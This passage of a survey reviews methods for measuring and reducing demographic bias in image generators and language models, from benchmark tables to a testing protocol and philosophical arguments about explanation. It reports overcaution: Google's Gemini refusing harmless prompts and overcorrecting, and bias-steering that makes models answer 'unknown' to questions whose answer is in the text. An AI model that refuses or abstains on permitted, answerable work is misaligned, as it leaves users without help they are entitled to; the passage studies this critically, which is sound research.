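An ablation study on a different model, which generates only faces, separated the effects of DiffLens's two main parts. The researchers replaced the sparse features with ordinary neurons, selected the most active units instead of using attribution, or did both. The similarity score compares each picture before and after the edit and has a maximum of 1.

| What the edit changed | How they chose it | Gender FD | FID | Similarity |
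|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.226 | 33.4 | – |
| Neurons | Most active | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.806 |
| Features | Most active | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.939 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.860 |
| Features | Attribution | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.948 |

Attribution accounts for most of the gain in balance, and choosing the most active features instead made the bias worse. Using sparse features mainly helps preserve the rest of the picture. Editing neurons changed it more and, when combined with attribution, noticeably lowered image quality. This fits the earlier biography experiment, where removing features preserved a classifier's accuracy better than removing neurons. But the ablation covers only gender and doesn't test random features, which had reduced gender skew in CLIP's image encoder almost as much as the gender features did.

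### Four repairs on the same test

Zaleska and colleagues tested their self-attention steering on the same benchmark as Shi and colleagues, so the results can be compared directly. Latent Direction learns a direction in the bottleneck for each group. The fine-tuned model is a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers retrained to produce a more even mix of groups.

| Method | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD | FID |
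|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99 to 120 |
| Self-attention steering | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 115 to 122 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 114 to 129 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161 |

Of the three attributes, DiffLens is best on gender and age, and Latent Direction is best on race. Zaleska and colleagues' claim that their method best balances fairness and image quality is debatable, because DiffLens has lower FD and FID on both gender and age. Their steering method clearly outperforms DiffLens only on race.

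The ranking may not be very stable. Four occupations are a small sample, and the results depend heavily on steering strength. In another of the paper's experiments, with different settings, self-attention steering had an FD of 0.273 for age, about twice the figure in the table.

### Editing the text encoder

Another way to reduce a stereotype that comes from a word such as "CEO" is to edit the word's activations before the U-Net receives them. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and the larger SDXL. Wu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's activations for 257,478 short biographies. For each of 28 occupations, they subtracted the average features of the women's biographies from those of the men's to get a gender direction.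 When someone requests a picture, the software subtracts a small multiple of the occupation's direction from the activation of the job title. For other occupations, it uses a weighted mix of the known directions.

The method is "model-agnostic" in that the same procedure works with any model that uses this family of text encoders, although each encoder needs its own autoencoder.

The edit had little effect on neutral prompts. The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 83 occupations and calculated the average share of the more common gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%. A perfectly fair model would average about 62% rather than 50%, because ten pictures rarely split evenly by chance. The edit therefore closed about 7% of the gap, and with so few pictures even that could be chance. In SDXL, the share fell by more than 6%, but the Inception Score, another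 measure of image quality, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3.

The effect is probably weak partly because the published formula always subtracts the male-minus-female direction. This should produce more women among plumbers, but also among nurses, who are already mostly women. The result also fits the finding that self-attention in the U-Net plays a large part in determining gender. If it does, no gentle edit of the text could remove most of the bias.

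Explicit requests for "a man" or "a woman" still worked after the edit. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures showing the wrong gender for these prompts fell from 0.84% to 0.06%. By contrast, an older method that Wu and colleagues included for comparison, which changes the text activations using a set of predefined prompts, produced a man in 99.6% of cases when prompted for a woman.

### Stereotypes in diffusion transformers

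Newer image generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 use diffusion transformers instead of a U-Net, so repairs designed for the U-Net's bottleneck don't transfer directly. In these transformers, the words and the regions of the picture share attention layers, so information can flow in both directions between them.

*FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used patching to find the layers that matter most for stereotypes in these models. Each pair of runs started from the same noise and used prompts that named the same occupation but different genders or races. The researchers patched only the image activations, one layer at a time, from the first run into the second during the early steps. They then measured how closely the resulting image resembled the one from the first run. The influence peaked sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX, and six layers stood out in Stable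 Diffusion 3.

The attention patterns suggest that different layers of FLUX have different roles. Layer 2 spreads its attention across the whole picture and seems to set the rough layout. At layer 18, the regions of the picture attend most strongly to the demographic word. Attention becomes global again around layer 54, which would help make the whole picture consistent with that word. This account is plausible but tentative. The patching score compares entire pictures, so layer 2 may score highly because it affects layout, whether or not it has much to do with gender. The prompts also named the gender or race explicitly, and the model may process them differently from prompts that leave it unspecified.

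Another experiment did use neutral prompts, which named an occupation without a demographic word. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text activations for these prompts soon became more similar to those for the stereotyped version than to those for the opposite version. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop, in which the emerging picture of a man makes the activations for "CEO" more male, and those activations in turn affect the picture.

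FairFlow learns a steering direction for each of the located layers. During the early steps only, it adds each direction to that layer's activations for the picture, and to no others. The researchers learned the directions on 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others. Their fairness score runs from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For gender, it is twice the share of the less common gender.

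| Fairness score | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, original | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| FLUX with FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, steering random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |

At face value, the less common gender rose from about 4% to 30% of FLUX's pictures. The true result may be closer to balance. With only six pictures per prompt, even a perfectly fair model would average only about 0.69 for gender if the researchers scored each occupation separately. The scores cannot be compared with the FD results for DiffLens because the formula, models and classifier all differ.

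In Stable Diffusion 3, steering random layers achieved roughly two thirds of FairFlow's improvement. Finding the right layers helps, but most of the benefit comes from adding a good direction. Zaleska and colleagues found something similar when they steered SDXL's pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best layers succeeded for 83% of pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers, though some of the pictures may have shown him without steering. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded for 91%, but changed the rest of the picture much more.

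FairFlow's main practical advantage is that it has little effect on speed or image quality. In Stable Diffusion 3, it adds 0.056 seconds per picture and lowers a standard image-quality score from 0.749 to 0.739. A competing method that adds instructions to the prompt reached a higher gender score than FairFlow in the same model, 0.648, but lowered the image-quality score to 0.484.

### Prompts that bring the bias back

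Most of these tests use short, uniform prompts such as "a photo of the face of a doctor". People who use image generators often add details, and those details can carry stereotypes of their own. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, first released in December 2025, searched for such details automatically. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, with instructions not to mention gender or race. The search favours prompts with a high value of

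J = log P(prompt) + λ log P(group | prompt)

The first term is higher for natural-sounding text. The second uses a small classifier on the image generator's activations to estimate how likely the picture is to show the chosen group, averaged over ten samples of noise. λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers then used another language model to help remove prompts that revealed the group through a pronoun or a gendered name.

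They applied the search to Stable Diffusion 1.5, to the fine-tuned version and to DiffLens. The table gives the share of pictures that showed a man.

| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Written by a language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Found by the search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

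Male and female occupations cancelled out in the original model's average of 53%, so that figure doesn't show that the model was fair. DiffLens overcorrected on the same prompts. A share of 31% corresponds to an FD of at least 0.27, much higher than the 0.046 that Shi and colleagues reported for their four occupations. The values of β that worked for those four evidently did not work for a longer list. With the prompts from the search, two thirds of DiffLens's pictures showed men.

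Small additions to a prompt shifted the gender mix of the images. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Artists were 58% male by default, 79% male when the prompt included "focusing intently" and 84% female when it included "ethereally beautiful".

Some of the prompts are less neutral than they should be. One published example describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being", and another describes an engineer wearing a red dress. A model that draws a woman in response is following the prompt. The evidence is more convincing for words such as "focus", which have no obvious connection to gender.

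The search was also less successful in other directions. In the fine-tuned model, its prompts for women produced 42% women, compared with 51% from the standard list. Its prompts for White people produced 40%, compared with 48% from prompts that a language model wrote without guidance. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, asking a language model for subtly biased prompts worked better than the search. In FLUX, this produced 81% men, while the search reached at most 68%, though the researchers had to limit the search to one noise sample in that model to save computing time. An auditor could therefore start by asking a language model for subtly biased prompts, then use the search if those prompts reveal no bias. The search takes about 2.4 minutes per prompt on a high-end chip.

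The discovered prompts can also help repair a model. Plitsis and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version further, either on such prompts or on the standard ones. When tested with strongly male-biased prompts, the model trained on standard prompts drew men 71% of the time, while the model trained on discovered prompts drew them 47% of the time. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it leaves open whether a new search would find other prompts that work against the retrained model.

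### When a classifier judges the pictures

All these results depend on software that assigns a gender, age or race to a face. Shi and colleagues used a classifier called FairFace, as did Zaleska and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used DeepFace, Chakraborty and colleagues used CLIP, and Wu and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each person looked male or female. None of these studies reports how often its classifier mislabelled the study's generated pictures.

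Modest classifier errors matter when differences in FD are this small. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of women as men and 2% of men as women. A set with equal numbers of each would then appear to be 54% male and have an FD of 0.057, worse than DiffLens's 0.046, while a set that was really 45% male would appear balanced. The difference between 0.046 for DiffLens and 0.050 for the fine-tuned model therefore means very little, but no plausible error rate could explain the drop from 0.564.

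Errors that differ between groups or occupations would be harder to notice. A classifier may rely on the same cues as the generator, such as short hair. An edit could then balance the classifier's labels by changing hairstyles, even though people would still see mostly men in the pictures. CLIP is a particularly poor choice of classifier because it has occupational stereotypes, and may be more likely to label a CEO of ambiguous gender as a man.

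The categories are also crude. All the studies treat gender as male or female. For race, the classifier that Plitsis and colleagues used counts Middle Eastern and Latino faces as White, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had a separate Hispanic category, so the same picture could count towards the majority in one study and a minority in the other. Shi and colleagues point out that the people in these pictures don't exist and so have no identity to check a label against. A classifier can at best estimate how a viewer would perceive them. Researchers could test those estimates by asking a varied group of people to label a sample of pictures from before and after each edit.

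### Repairs that skew a second attribute

An edit that balances gender can also change age or race. Shi and colleagues show examples from two older debiasing methods. One changed the apparent race of some of the people, and the other made a man look older. DiffLens preserved age and race better in the pictures they selected, but some of its features also affect more than one attribute. The feature for a face turned to the side affects both age and gender, and strengthening the features for Black people often produced short hair as well.

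The benchmark results would not reveal this problem, because each score covers only the attribute that the edit was meant to balance. Suppose an edit changes half the firefighters in a set of images from men to women, but also makes most of those women look young. The gender score would be perfect, but the images would suggest that female firefighters are young.

FairFlow's test of gender and race together comes closest to addressing this, since it counts combinations such as Black women. It improved the combined fairness score substantially in both models, though in Stable Diffusion 3 the image-quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.670. Steering more strongly lowered the combined fairness score from 0.494 to 0.336 and the quality score to 0.551.

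Any of these methods could be checked with less work, because the researchers already have the edited pictures and classifiers for several attributes. They could run the age and race classifiers on the pictures from the gender edit and report the results separately for men and women.

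## How to tell whether a repair made the model fairer

Developers usually judge a repair by whether a bias score falls. For language models, the score often comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. One of BBQ's two scores can fall because the model answers fewer questions, even if the answers it still gives become more stereotyped. Scores for image generators measure the distance from a target mix of social groups, and people disagree about what the target should be.

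### An ambiguous question and a clear one

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses 325 hand-written templates, each about a stereotype with documented evidence of harm. Filling in different groups and names turns each template into many questions.

In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is who is bad at maths, and the options are the girl, the boy and a phrase such as "not known". The text gives no evidence either way, so "not known" is correct. The clear version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes "the girl" correct. Other versions swap the children, so that the correct answer contradicts the stereotype, or ask who is good at maths. Asking both questions helps distinguish a stereotype about maths from a tendency to pick "the girl" whatever the question.

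An answer counts as stereotyped if it is "the girl" for who is bad at maths or "the boy" for who is good at it. BBQ's basic score measures how far the answers lean towards the stereotype. This lean is 1 if every answer other than "unknown" is stereotyped, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. The clear score is simply the lean on the clear questions. For the ambiguous score, Parrish and colleagues multiplied the lean by the share of wrong answers, because a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. But "unknown" is always correct for an ambiguous question, so the share of wrong answers is just the share of questions for which the model names a person:

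ambiguous score = answer rate × lean

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 ambiguous questions by naming a person, and 60 of those answers are stereotyped. Its lean is 0.5 and its score is 0.40. After a repair, it names a person in only 20 answers, 16 of them stereotyped. The lean rises to 0.6, but the score falls to 0.12.

That drop is an improvement in one respect, since the model now makes 20 unfounded judgments instead of 80. But a developer can't conclude from this alone that the stereotype itself has weakened. It may reappear in a task that doesn't offer "unknown" as an option, such as choosing which of two applicants to interview. The model may also have started to answer "unknown" even when the text gives the answer.

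### Models that mostly decline

Ordinary post-training can have the same effect as this imaginary repair. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 language models on more than a million prompts and concluded that instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited 12 models, most of them designed to choose between options without writing text. Jev, a commercial model, chose "unknown" for 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so its bias score on those questions was bound to be close to zero. But the probabilities it gave the other two options still leaned towards the stereotype. If a model gives "unknown" 90%, "the girl" 8% and "the boy" 2%, its answer looks unbiased, but the lean in its probabilities is 0.6. The paper also cites a test in which removing the option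 to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped answers.

A single bias score cannot distinguish a weakly stereotyped model from a strongly stereotyped one that usually says "unknown". *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) therefore estimates three tendencies for each model: to give the stereotyped answer, to give the opposite answer and to say "unknown".

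### Steering that made a model answer less

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined how much this affects the steering methods that developers use against bias. They worked with 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories and five models, although only the three Qwen models took the questions in every category. To find a direction, they subtracted the average activation for anti-stereotyped answers from the average for stereotyped ones. They then edited the activations at one layer:

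v′ = v − α(v · u)u

With α = 1, this removes the direction u in the ordinary way. The main results use α = 8, which moves an activation from position 2 along u to position −14. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories and the clear score fell in eight. The table shows five of the categories. The lean is the ambiguous score divided by the answer rate.

| Category | Answer rate | Ambiguous score | Lean on ambiguous questions | Clear score |
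|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.915 → 0.815 | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.46 → 0.09 | 0.066 → −0.005 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Nationality | 0.913 → 0.872 | 0.112 → 0.011 | 0.12 → 0.01 | −0.013 → −0.040 |
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

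For religion, the model's lean grew even though the ambiguous score improved slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. The share of questions the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, so its lean rose from 0.075 ÷ 0.845 = 0.089 to 0.072 ÷ 0.485 = 0.148. The clear score also got worse, and a developer who reported only the ambiguous score would have shown a small improvement and missed both problems.

Religion is the exception, however. The same division gives a smaller lean in the other ten categories, and the lean shrank by more than two thirds in eight of them. Answering fewer questions therefore explains only part of the improvement on the ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test. Across 99 combinations of settings, the change in answer rate typically accounted for 4% of the change in stereotyped answers, though it accounted for more than half in 17% of the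 combinations.

The drop in clear scores in eight of 11 categories is only partly encouraging, because in four of those eight, including nationality, the score was already below zero and moved further away from it. In the two smaller Qwen models, the clear score fell at least as often as the ambiguous one.

### Declining when the answer is in the text

Li and colleagues tested whether steering made the model better at recognizing ambiguous questions or just more likely to answer "unknown" to any question. They used 250 ambiguous and 250 clear questions from each of six categories. Steering changed the answer to "unknown" for 23.1% of the ambiguous questions, where that is correct, and for 20.8% of the clear ones, where it is an error. Because the two rates are so close, steering evidently made "unknown" more likely in general and did not teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of question.

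These errors were spread very unevenly across categories. Of the 312 clear questions that flipped, 208 were about religion, 82 were about gender identity, and 22 were about the other four categories. Accuracy on the clear religion questions was 8.4% after steering. The religion sample can't be typical of the full set, because 79.6% of its ambiguous questions flipped to "unknown", which is incompatible with the full set's answer rate of 48.5%. The effect was more moderate on the full set of age questions, where "unknown" answers to clear questions rose from 0% to 9.4% and accuracy fell from 65.4% to 47.5%.

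The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers extracted an answer. They averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and chose the option with the highest average. With this method, steering raised "unknown" answers by 20.2 percentage points on one sample of 600 questions. When they summed the log-probabilities instead, steering raised "unknown" answers by 2.1 points and did not change the rate of stereotyped answers. Neither method measures what the model would write in a conversation.

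On StereoSet, a benchmark whose third option is an irrelevant sentence, steering hardly changed how often the models chose a sensible continuation. The problem seems to occur only when one option is an acceptable way of not answering. That could help explain why the steering directions in *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), which were tuned on BBQ, improved results by 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet. The directions may also have fitted BBQ's questions too closely.

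### Bias directions that capture confidence

According to Li and colleagues, an earlier paper by Stephanie Buttigieg and colleagues, *Latent Space Bias Directions in LLMs Capture Confidence, Not Fairness* (2026), showed that a direction calculated from contrasting prompts can encode confidence, so steering along it makes the model decline to answer. This is plausible because, if a model finds stereotyped answers easier to predict, its average activations for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers will differ in confidence as well as in content.

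Li and colleagues' measurements mostly fit this account. Steering made "unknown" more probable at every layer they tried. The steering direction was also almost at right angles to the direction that most affects the choice between the two people, about as a random direction would be.

One of their arguments doesn't work, though. They tried to repair the direction by removing an estimated axis for non-committal answers. This left the direction almost unchanged, and they concluded that the direction and the axis were the same. If the two had been the same, removing the axis would have left almost nothing of the direction. The result suggests instead that the estimated axis had little to do with the direction.

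Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a more general reason to distrust the names of directions. He trained a single steering direction that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. A developer who tests a "gender direction" at one strength and deploys it at another may therefore change the model's behaviour in a way the test didn't show.

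### A direction that leaves the answer rate alone

Li and colleagues then built a direction from gradients. For each practice question, software calculates how small changes to the activation would affect the scores of the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" options. Averaging over questions gives three gradients, g_S, g_A and g_U, and the new direction is

w = g − (g · u)u, where g = g_A − g_S and u is g_U scaled to length 1

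The difference g is a direction that changes the model's preference between the two people. The subtraction removes the part of g that would also change the score for "unknown" when the edit is small.

They tested both directions in Qwen2.5-7B on held-out templates. The original direction raised "unknown" answers by 7.1 points and lowered accuracy on clear questions from 48.3% to 45.8%. The gradient direction lowered "unknown" answers by 0.5 points and raised accuracy to 49.3%. It also did far less damage on ordinary text, raising perplexity from 11.6 to 12.8, while the original direction raised it to 101.3.

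The improvement in preference was small, at 1.6 points compared with 0.4. Gradient directions performed about as well without the subtraction, so the gain seems to come from using gradients.

Llama-3.2-3B is a counterexample. With the original direction, its answer rate barely changed in five of six categories, while its clear score fell in all six. Li and colleagues count this as a genuine change in preference, and the gradient direction made the preference measure worse. But the original direction overshot. Five of the six clear scores ended further from zero than they began, and one went from 0.083 to −0.381, so a mild lean towards stereotypes became a stronger lean against them.

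### Comparing steering with one line of text

Li and colleagues also used the age questions to compare several repairs of Qwen2.5-7B, including a one-line addition to the prompt. An even split would put the last column at 50%.

| Repair | Questions answered | Stereotyped answers, as a share of all questions | Stereotyped answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 50.9% | 51.5% |
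| Random direction | 99% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Bias direction, added | 99% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| Bias direction, removed with α = 8 | 78% | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| One-line prompt | 86% | 39.6% | 46.1% |
| Prompt and removal together | 55% | 30.6% | 55.3% |

Combining the prompt with removal produced the fewest stereotyped answers overall, but a larger share of the remaining answers was stereotyped than in any other result in the table. The prompt alone, a single sentence that required no access to the weights, gave the largest real reduction in the preference for stereotyped answers, from 51.5% to 46.1% of the answers given.

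It is less clear whether that reduction made the model fairer, because 51.5% was already close to an even split and 46.1% is further from one. Adding the direction came closest to an even split, at 48.9%, without making the model answer less.

Siddique and colleagues found that steering beat prompting in all their comparisons, so the prompt's good result on one category in one small model isn't enough to show which method is better. Anti-bias instructions can also fail in realistic prompts, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. The instructions are still a useful baseline, because a repair that needs access to the weights should work better than a one-sentence instruction.

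### Equal shares, real shares and what the user asked for

For BBQ's ambiguous questions, a target of no lean toward or against a stereotype is easy to defend. Parrish and colleagues accept that older adults are more likely to have trouble hearing, but that doesn't justify assuming that a particular older person in a story does. The right target is harder to choose when a model generates a whole group of people, such as a hundred pictures of nurses.

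A target of equal shares for each group needs no statistics and avoids suggesting that a job belongs to one kind of person, but it misdescribes most occupations. Real-world shares are more accurate, but someone has to decide which country and year to use, and whether to count everyone in the job or only new entrants. Matching those shares also repeats whatever discrimination produced them.

The choice of target can change whether a repair counts as an improvement. Suppose 88% of a country's nurses are women, and so are 88% of the nurses that a generator draws. The generator's fairness discrepancy is 0 when measured against the real share and 0.54 against an even split. An edit that makes half the drawn nurses men swaps the two figures, so it is a complete success by the second target and a serious distortion by the first. If the generator had started at 98% women, both targets would have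 favoured drawing more men until the share of women fell to 88%. Developers can therefore start correcting an exaggerated imbalance before they agree on a target.

Users also see only a few pictures at a time. A generator that matched the 88% exactly would still show only women in 60% of sets of four. Accuracy over thousands of pictures may therefore do little to improve the impression each user gets.

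Sometimes the user's request determines whether a repair made the model fairer. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse groups of people when users asked for German soldiers from the Second World War or the founders of the United States. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people within weeks of launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

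Gemini had both overcorrected and refused too often, and BBQ's score on ambiguous questions can miss the same two faults. A test with only prompts like "a photo of a doctor" would have missed them too. A test set for image generators needs some prompts that don't specify a demographic group, some that name one, and some that imply one through a time or place.

When a prompt doesn't specify a demographic group, the user's intent usually doesn't determine what mix of groups the pictures should show, and the purpose of the pictures is a better guide. Equal shares make sense for a careers brochure. For invented patients in medical training, each group's actual disease rates matter more, because students who learn the wrong rates may misjudge real patients.

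### Fairness criteria that conflict

Decisions about people raise a similar problem, because several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. An employer who interviews all the qualified applicants and no one else makes no mistakes but has a selection gap of 30 percentage points. If the employer closes the gap by interviewing 45 people from each group, it has to turn away at least 15 qualified people from A and interview at least 15 unqualified people from B.

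Mistakes in real screening create a further conflict. Suppose that in each group, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it selects are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified and selected | 12 of 40 | 6 of 70 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the unqualified who are selected | 30% | 9% |

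An unqualified applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. Equalising that rate would make one of the other rates unequal. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proved in the 2010s that such conflicts are unavoidable whenever the groups differ in the share of people who qualify and the predictions are imperfect.

Counterfactual pairs avoid the conflict by giving both candidates the same qualifications, so a fair model should treat them alike. But a model that treats every pair alike would still have the 30-point gap among the applicants in the example, and it could close that gap only by treating some equally qualified people differently.

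Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2021) that the choice of fairness criterion depends on beliefs about the data. Someone who thinks the recorded qualifications reflect ability will want people with similar records to receive similar decisions. Someone who thinks the groups are equally able, and that unequal opportunities explain the differences in their records, will want similar selection rates. Testing the model can't show which belief is right, so a developer has to state which criterion a repair is meant to satisfy.

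### A protocol for testing a repair

The following tests would detect most of the misleading results described so far. Several of these tests come from the protocol that Li and colleagues propose.

1. Write down the target and the fairness criterion before running anything. Measure the distance from the target in both directions, so that an overcorrection doesn't count as progress.

2. Choose the layer and strength with one set of prompts and report results from another. Split BBQ by template, because questions from the same template are nearly copies. Include prompts as detailed as those that real users write, since such details can bring a bias back in image generators as well as in hiring.

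3. Test the kind of output that people will receive. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts bias measures by whether they use internal representations, probabilities or generated text, and an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in another.

4. Report the answer rate and the lean separately, for questions the model should answer and for those it shouldn't. Repeat each question with the options in a different order. In the audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, swapping two options changed anywhere from none to 72.6% of a model's choices.

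5. Apply the same edit with random directions of the same length. For age, Li and colleagues' direction lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 3 points, while random ones changed it by about 0.2 on average. For religion, the real direction did no better than random ones, which would have been easy to miss without this control.

6. Run the unedited model with a one-line instruction against bias, and score it in exactly the same way.

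7. Check the groups that the repair did not target, and combinations of groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that repairs aimed at race lowered a combined score for neutrality and sensible language by 1.70 points on race and by 3.20 on professions. The two parts of such a score need separate reporting, for the same reason that the answer rate and the lean do.

8. Measure general ability at the strength that users will get. In the cross-model comparison, steering Qwen2.5-7B with α = 8 cut its accuracy on exam questions from 54.5% to 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

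9. Ask the repaired model to identify the attribute directly, if users may need it to. *GGSS* (2026), a steering method for models that process pictures, did this for gender and race. The strength that minimised bias greatly reduced the models' ability to report the targeted attribute from close-ups of faces, whereas a moderate strength kept that ability and much of the reduction in bias.

10. Repeat the tests whenever the model or its standing instructions change, because the results describe only the version tested.

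## The ethical case for explaining bias, and the case against relying on it

A developer could run all of those tests on a repair and still not know why the original model was biased. The tests compare outputs, so a repair found by trial and error could pass them all. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough. Some argue that an institution owes an explanation to the people it uses these systems to judge. Others argue that it owes them fair results, and that explanations are at best one way to achieve them.

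### Contesting a decision and planning around it

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, asks what applicants without a lawyer in the family would have done with the same information. Most, she thinks, would not have complained. Her argument for a moral right to explanation has four premises:

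1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan around those rules and challenge mistakes.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Protecting the interest requires explanations.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

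She concludes that people have a right to explanations from institutions of this kind.

Behm's case seems to count against the third premise, because his father had only some evidence of discrimination and it was enough for a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that evidence is useful only to people who can interpret it. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it.

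The fourth premise faces a dilemma because an explanation simple enough to follow may leave out what mattered, while one tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rule and free experts to help them use it. Her example is Australian software that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the person was entitled to benefits. Anyone who knew this rule could challenge the debt without knowing how the software had processed their case.

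Vredenburgh's argument supports publishing rules more than it supports attribution scores or patching, because she asks for the rule, the reasons for it and general facts about how people can meet it, rather than the causal history of each decision. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) likewise object that current approaches concentrate on describing how a system works.

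A language model that screens résumés may not follow any rule that an employer could publish. The employer can disclose its prompt and criteria, but these may not describe what the model does. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the prompts warned against discrimination, but the models' decisions still differed by race. Explanation methods could therefore support Vredenburgh's right to explanation indirectly, by helping to check whether a published rule is accurate.

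### Answering for harm

Suppose an AI hiring assistant has been turning away qualified women for a year. The people responsible should be able to say why this happened and how they will prevent it from happening again. They can do neither if the recruiters simply followed the model's advice and nobody can explain the model, so they need explanations. Buijsman (2026) develops an argument of this kind in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. He also discusses a political version by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that power over other people must meet standards of legitimacy even when it produces good results.

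The argument conflates taking responsibility for bias with knowing its mechanism. A company can admit fault, compensate the women and withdraw the model without knowing which layers caused the problem. Buijsman notes that some philosophers doubt whether responsibility is ever absent in such cases. Knowing the mechanism matters more for prevention, but he concedes that hopes for targeted fixes may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it.

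The most useful explanation of a bias is often an account of what the developers did. When Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers, for example, Google explained them by describing how it had tuned the system, not by describing the model's activations. Gao and colleagues could only guess why newer models favour Black names, because they had no access to records of the models' post-training. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep such records, but a weaker reason to trace every bias to a model's internal components.

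### Unjust use or relevant difference

Whether it is unjust for a model to treat two groups differently depends partly on why it does so. It seems to follow that nobody can judge the difference without knowing its cause.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the first premise clearly holds. Richer students can afford to train for a standardised test and retake it, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that takes group membership into account could then be both more accurate and fairer than one that ignores it. Conversely, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that a model can meet every standard fairness criterion in its outputs while its reasoning is deeply unfair.

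But knowing the cause of a bias doesn't settle the moral question. Deck and colleagues quote a paper that calls an algorithm fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. By that definition, the model in the college example becomes unfair if it corrects for unequal access to training, while a model that ignores race but relies on a proxy for it is fair. LIME, SHAP and similar methods do not account for such correlations, so a low score for race does not guarantee equal treatment.

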